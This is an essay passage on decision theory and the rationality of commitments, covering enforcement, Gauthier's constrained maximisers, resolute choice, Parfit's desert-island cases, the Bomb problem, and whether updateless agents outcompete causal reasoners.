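As with fines for threats, the penalty for breaking a promise has to grow as the chance of detection falls, and if nobody could find out, no penalty would be enough. The injured party can complain, but onlookers may have little reason to believe the complaint because, as Melkonyan, Zeitoun and Chater (2021) point out in *The Cognitive Foundations of Tacit Commitments*, purely self-interested people will report whatever suits them.

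Reputation also stops being an incentive in a last encounter, as in the chain-store paradox. Melkonyan and colleagues imagine two farmers who help with each other's harvest on alternate days. Suppose the harvest lasts ten days, and each day's help lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other farmer's by 3. If both help throughout, each gains 10. But two best-responders who reason backwards from the last day never start helping, so both gain nothing.

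People cooperate much more than this in experiments with similar games. Melkonyan and colleagues explain the cooperation by "virtual bargaining", in which people work out what they would have agreed to if they had talked, and treat that as a commitment. People judge each possible agreement by how they would fare if the other side kept it or if the other side departed from it for gain, whichever is worse. If the farmers alternate and each stops when the other does, the only profitable way to cheat is to stay home on the last day. The farmer who loses that day's help still gains 7. If she gave all five of her days first, she could end up with −5, so she would never agree to that.

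This gives the farmers a reason to start without outside enforcement. It works because both can infer the same natural bargain. In Chicken, though, each driver might infer that the natural bargain is for the other to Swerve.

High stakes also limit enforcement, because an offender can't lose more than she has. If Ann owns $20,000 and would gain $50,000 by breaking a promise, a fine won't stop her even if she is certain to pay it. *Precommitments* observes that children and complete outsiders have trouble finding business partners, partly because a community can do little to them if they break a contract.

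The redundancy argument also takes the penalty for granted, but someone has to impose it. A farmer whose neighbour stays home on the last day may be furious, but a quarrel would hurt him too, and the harvest is already over. If he is a best-responder, his threat to quarrel is empty. A rule that people who fail to punish are themselves punished can get everyone to comply without commitment-based reasoning, but it may be fragile. In practice, some people probably punish because they are angry, or because they said they would. So although enforcement makes commitment-based reasoning unnecessary for Ann, the people who enforce may still use it.

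### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

Some philosophers argue that a promise can bind a rational agent even when breaking it would bring no penalty. The best known is David Gauthier, whose *Morals by Agreement* (1986) describes a "constrained maximiser" who keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people who have the same disposition, and otherwise does whatever is best for herself. As MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues that acquiring this disposition is rational because it benefits you, and that acting on it is rational once you have it.

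The disposition helps its holder only if others can detect it. Gauthier thought people were "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions "not with certainty, but as more than mere guesswork". The Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier shows roughly how translucent they need to be. Its payoffs are 5 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 6 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. Suppose half the people Ann might meet are constrained maximisers and half are best-responders.

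1. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other 80 percent of the time and cooperate. Otherwise both defect.
2. A best-responder always defects, but fools a constrained maximiser into cooperating 40 percent of the time.
3. Constrained maximisers then average 2.4 and best-responders 2.0, so the disposition pays.
4. If best-responders could fool them 60 percent of the time, the averages would be 2.3 and 2.5, and the disposition would no longer pay.

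The dividing line is about 53 percent. If only one person in ten were a constrained maximiser, the line would fall to about 23 percent, so the first people to adopt that disposition would need to be much better judges of character.

Parfit objected that it would be better still to seem trustworthy while remaining self-interested. Gauthier first answered that people are too translucent to manage this. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit says that Gauthier later gave up the claim that we couldn't deceive others, and argued instead that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely would probably outweigh the costs. Parfit asked what those benefits could be if we could get away with insincerity. Peace of mind is one, but it seems too small to support the whole theory. Gauthier's argument is therefore strongest for agents that others can read well, and it helps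 least in the unobserved cases where penalties also fail.

### Resolute choice, and a crash in Chicken

Edward McClennen, who examined Gauthier's theory in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, defended a related idea called resolute choice. A "resolute" chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because she adopted it. A "sophisticated" chooser instead predicts what she will want later and adopts only plans that she will then want to carry out. If she can't trust her later self, she has to spend resources on binding herself.

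Suppose Ann can make a deal that is worth 200 dollars to her if she keeps her word, but once the other side has done its part, she could gain another 80 by breaking it. If she is sophisticated, she pays a lawyer 50 dollars to draw up a binding contract and ends up with 150. If she is resolute, she saves the fee and gets 200. McClennen defends resoluteness on the ground that it saves resources she values both when she plans and when she acts. But when it is time to act, she could still get 280 by breaking her word, and a best-responder will ask why she should settle for 200. The other side must also believe that she is resolute, or it will insist on the contract.

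Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, discusses a way of thinking that may tempt a resolute agent. In a game where both players choose at once, each acts as if she were choosing first and the other would see her choice and respond. If both drivers in Chicken think this way, they crash. Gibbard doesn't present this as an objection to resolute choice. He and McClennen agreed that the reasoning is defective, but McClennen thought the standard assumptions of game theory lead to it, and Gibbard disagreed.

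Gibbard's answer depends on two readings of "if". Suppose you have won prizes of $58 and $67, and you can collect them only by marking the correct total on a test. Because you are reliable at arithmetic, you can say before doing the sum, "if I am going to conclude that the total is 130, then it is 130". But it would be silly to mark 130 just because you would like $130, since marking it wouldn't make it the right answer.

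Similarly, a driver may believe that her opponent will work out what is rational and expect her to do it. This lets her conclude "if I am going to go Straight, he expects me to", but not "if I were to go Straight, he would have expected it and would Swerve". Game theory relies only on the first claim, and the crash happens when drivers reason from the second.

Any agent that treats a private resolution as though the other side had already seen it makes the same mistake. This does little damage when the resolution is to keep a promise, because the two sides have already settled who will do what, but in Chicken they haven't settled that.

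### Parfit's island

Parfit accepted that Gauthier's dispositions can be useful, but he denied that this makes it rational to act on them. In his main example, you and I share a desert island, and each of us can see exactly how the other is disposed to act. You become a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out their threats, even when doing so harms them greatly. You have a bomb that would kill us both, and you make me your slave by threatening to explode it. My only escape is to become a threat-ignorer. Once you can see that I ignore all threats, you have no reason to make any.

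Then we both have bad luck. In a lapse of attention, you threaten to blow us up unless I give you a coconut. If I act on my disposition, I refuse and we die.

Gauthier at first held that it is rational for me to act on a disposition if I acquired it because I reasonably expected it to make my life go better. On this view I should refuse, and he accepted that. He later required that I still have reason to think that acquiring the disposition made my life better, and I no longer have such a reason once you have made the fatal threat.

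Parfit then changed the story. Suppose my disposition saved my life some time ago, so acquiring it was worthwhile even if it kills me now. Suppose also that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, and I will soon be free if I hand over the coconut. On Gauthier's revised view, it is still rational for me to refuse and die. Parfit suggested that Gauthier narrow his view further, so that it is rational to act on a disposition only if having it is making my life go better *now*.

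This gives a sensible answer on the island but weakens the case for keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps me while I negotiate an agreement. But if I could later break the agreement quickly and in secret, I would be better off if I stopped being trustworthy just long enough to do it. Parfit's criticism therefore brings us back to the unobserved acts that penalties can't deter.

He concluded that it can be rational to acquire a disposition even though the acts it leads to are irrational. In another of his examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily mad, and the robber, seeing that threats are now useless, leaves. While he is mad, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but it is hard to believe that burning the manuscripts was.

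Gauthier might reply that we couldn't become disposed to do something we believed to be irrational, so we had better believe that it is rational. Parfit answered that a useful belief can still be false. For example, if a demon rewarded everyone who believed that rational people must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie, this belief would be useful but false.

The two theories agree about which dispositions to acquire, and differ only over whether the resulting acts are rational. This difference matters in practice because an agent that agrees with Parfit will look for a way to avoid acting on its disposition when the coconut threat comes. If others can foresee this, the agent will need a drug, a contract or a reprogrammed mind to make its commitments credible.

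### "Commitment theory" and the Bomb

A recent proposal tries to separate the two questions in a similar way. On this view, updateless theories were never really theories of rational choice, and "commitment theory" would be a better name for them. Almost everyone agrees that it can be good to bind yourself before facing a blackmailer who can predict you. So you could make one "great commitment" now, to do whatever it would have been good to have bound yourself to do. You would then act much as functional decision theory recommends, without having to claim that each act is rational. Your motive would be more like loyalty to your past self.

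The proposal tests this on a version of Bomb, a case that the philosopher William MacAskill devised against functional decision theory. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two transparent boxes, Left or Right. Omega, a predictor that died long ago, set them up:

- Right contains a glitter bomb that will cost you hours of cleaning.
- Left is empty if Omega predicted that you would take Left. If it predicted that you would take Right, Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death.

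Omega makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You look into Left and see the deadly bomb.

A policy of taking Right almost guarantees hours of cleaning, while a policy of taking Left carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of a terrible death. Unless that death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning, Left is the better policy to have committed to. Under functional decision theory, you should therefore take Left, even though you can see that it will kill you.

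The Bomb thought experiment removes every social reason for keeping a commitment, since nobody remains to reward or punish you. Most people's instinct is to take Right. The proposal makes taking Left easier to understand, as something a person might do out of honour. Even on this account, Left remains counterintuitive, and people may be unable to go through with it. Supporters of functional decision theory can fairly reply that such an agent almost never faces a bomb. The case is therefore better evidence about what we mean by "rational" than about how well such agents would do.

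The new name also doesn't solve the commitment race. The great commitment covers whatever "would have been good" to commit to, and the proposal leaves the details to later research. Two drivers who have both made it can still crash in Chicken, like any two updateless drivers.

### Does everyday life contain Newcomb's problem?

Penalties don't cover cases involving predictors, but that would hardly matter if commitment-based reasoning helped only with imaginary ones. Nate Soares, one of the developers of functional decision theory, has argued that ordinary social life is full of problems like Newcomb's, because people constantly leak information about how they make decisions. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* disputes three of his examples.

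In one, your trustworthiness affects both what you do and the tiny facial expressions by which others judge you. It may therefore seem that cheating is evidence that your face has already given you away. DiGiovanni answers with an argument called the tickle defence:

1. People who cheat may look less trustworthy on average, because temptation causes both the cheating and the expression.
2. Someone who is deciding whether to cheat already knows how tempted she is.
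3. Given that knowledge, her final choice tells her little more about how her face looked.

The second example is poker, where players reveal their plans through their expressions. DiGiovanni thinks keeping a poker face is simply a way of causing others to believe something. The third is a job candidate who does better if she is going to be bold, because knowing she will be gives her a confident manner. If she resolves before the interview to be bold, the resolution causes the confident manner, so a causal decision theorist can recommend it. If she arrives without that resolution and seems shy, a bold answer can't undo the first impression.

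A commenter replied that trying to look like someone who won't back down isn't quite the same as being one. DiGiovanni regarded refusing to back down as a habit people build over time, and building it affects how others react through ordinary cause and effect. He also granted that people don't know themselves perfectly.

The remaining connection between a person's choice and whether others trusted her matters only if it is strong enough to change her decision. Suppose Ann would gain 100 dollars by cheating, and being trusted is worth 500 dollars to her. Even under evidential decision theory, she should refrain only if cheating would make it at least 20 percentage points less likely that others had trusted her, given everything she already knows about herself. DiGiovanni's argument makes it doubtful that many everyday choices have a connection that strong. But the argument rests on a few examples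 rather than measurements, and it applies less well to agents that know little about how they themselves work.

### Which agents would do better?

Even if such problems are rare, updateless agents might gradually outcompete causal reasoners by doing better in them. DiGiovanni used to find this argument convincing but changed his mind. A causal reasoner who expects to meet a predictor can commit in advance and get the same benefits. An updateless agent can act without preparing, but only if others had some reason to expect that of it. If it had never reasoned that way before, it needs a separate argument that its new decision is linked to the others' decisions.

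Another commenter objected to DiGiovanni that if causal reasoners have to commit to behaving like updateless agents to compete, then competition does favour updateless behaviour. DiGiovanni replied that it favours agents whose visible commitments lead others to treat them well. This advantage doesn't extend to situations in which nobody saw the commitment. A causal reasoner who had no chance to commit before a one-off counterfactual mugging would refuse to pay the 100 dollars.

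The result depends partly on whether the agents share a coin toss. If each agent in a large population faces its own toss, the payers are $4,950 richer on average, and they should spread at the expense of agents that neither pay nor commit. If a single toss covers the whole population and lands tails, every payer is $100 poorer.

Ordinary commitment devices also have costs. Suppose an updateless agent's partners can see that it keeps its word, while a causal reasoner must pay 50 dollars for each binding contract. Over ten deals, the updateless agent saves 500 dollars. But if it also keeps two promises that it could have broken unnoticed for a gain of 300 dollars each, it ends up 100 dollars behind. Which agent comes out ahead depends on how much binding contracts cost and how often breaches would go unnoticed.

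Some training methods seem to favour causal reasoning. DiGiovanni cites Bell and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that, under certain assumptions, a common kind of reinforcement learning can settle only on policies that take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a paper on functional decision theory, was also unpersuaded that the theory's followers do better. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he considers a victim who can avoid ruin by making a single payment of one dollar to a blackmailer. Under functional decision theory, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this victim is already being blackmailed. He agrees that the theory's followers may face fewer blackmailers over a lifetime, but someone could just as well set out to punish them for following it.

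Schwarz also suggests giving an agent pride so that it resists blackmail. If it would rather bring down the blackmailer than submit, refusing is its best response, and it needs no unusual decision theory. Similarly, an agent that cares about its partner will cooperate in many Prisoner's Dilemmas. Such motives can produce the same behavior as commitment-based reasoning, even without enforcement. But they don't make agents' demands compatible, so two proud drivers can crash as easily as two updateless ones.

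### When a community punishes an agent for keeping its word

Enforcement can also work against commitments. If a driver hits another car because she had resolved never to Swerve, a court won't excuse her on the grounds that the resolution had the best expected payoff when she made it. She would have kept the benefits of her policy while other people shared the risk.

A best-responder whose threat has failed already wants to back down, and a penalty for carrying out the threat gives her another reason. An updateless agent weights the penalty by its prior probability that the threat will fail, so the penalty has little effect if that probability is low. Suppose an updateless driver's prior probability that the other driver will Swerve is 80 percent. Her expected payoff is 2.4 from going Straight and 1.8 from Swerving. A fine for crashing has to be more than 3 to change her mind, because she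 expects to pay it only one time in five. If the probability is 95 percent, the fine has to be more than 18. Punishing crashes is therefore a poor way to deter overconfident agents, and the community may do better to penalize the threats themselves as well.

Promises don't usually face this pressure, because someone who keeps a promise at her own expense normally helps the person she made it to, and onlookers want people like that around. But a community will punish a man who keeps his promise to commit a murder, and it may admire a woman who spends more on pursuing a thief than he stole. In most cases, though, enforcement and commitment-based reasoning both support keeping a promise, while only commitment-based reasoning supports carrying out a harmful threat.

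Parfit saw a similar difference. He found some appeal in the idea that if trustworthiness has benefited you, you should stay true to it after it becomes a burden. He found much less in the idea that you should die for a coconut because ignoring threats once saved your life. Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, describes a moral version of the point, applied to nuclear weapons. On this argument, no truly moral agent could be ready to retaliate, because retaliation comes only after deterrence has failed and so inflicts enormous harm for no useful purpose.

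Gauthier changed his view of threats. In 1984 he defended a deterrer who carries out her threat after it has failed, arguing that the value of her policy had depended on her willingness to do so. He returned to the subject in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). According to MacIntosh's *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, the earlier theory endorses carrying out both assurances and threats, but the later one endorses carrying out only assurances.

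One rule that separates them is to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made it. The traveller from the desert pays her 1,000 dollars, because without the promise she would be dead. If a driver in Chicken has threatened to go Straight and sees that the other driver won't yield, she Swerves, because crashing would give her 0 and she could have expected 1.5 without the threat. An agent known to follow this rule would gain little by racing to make threats, since nobody would believe them. But it also couldn't deter an attacker with a threat it would regret carrying out.
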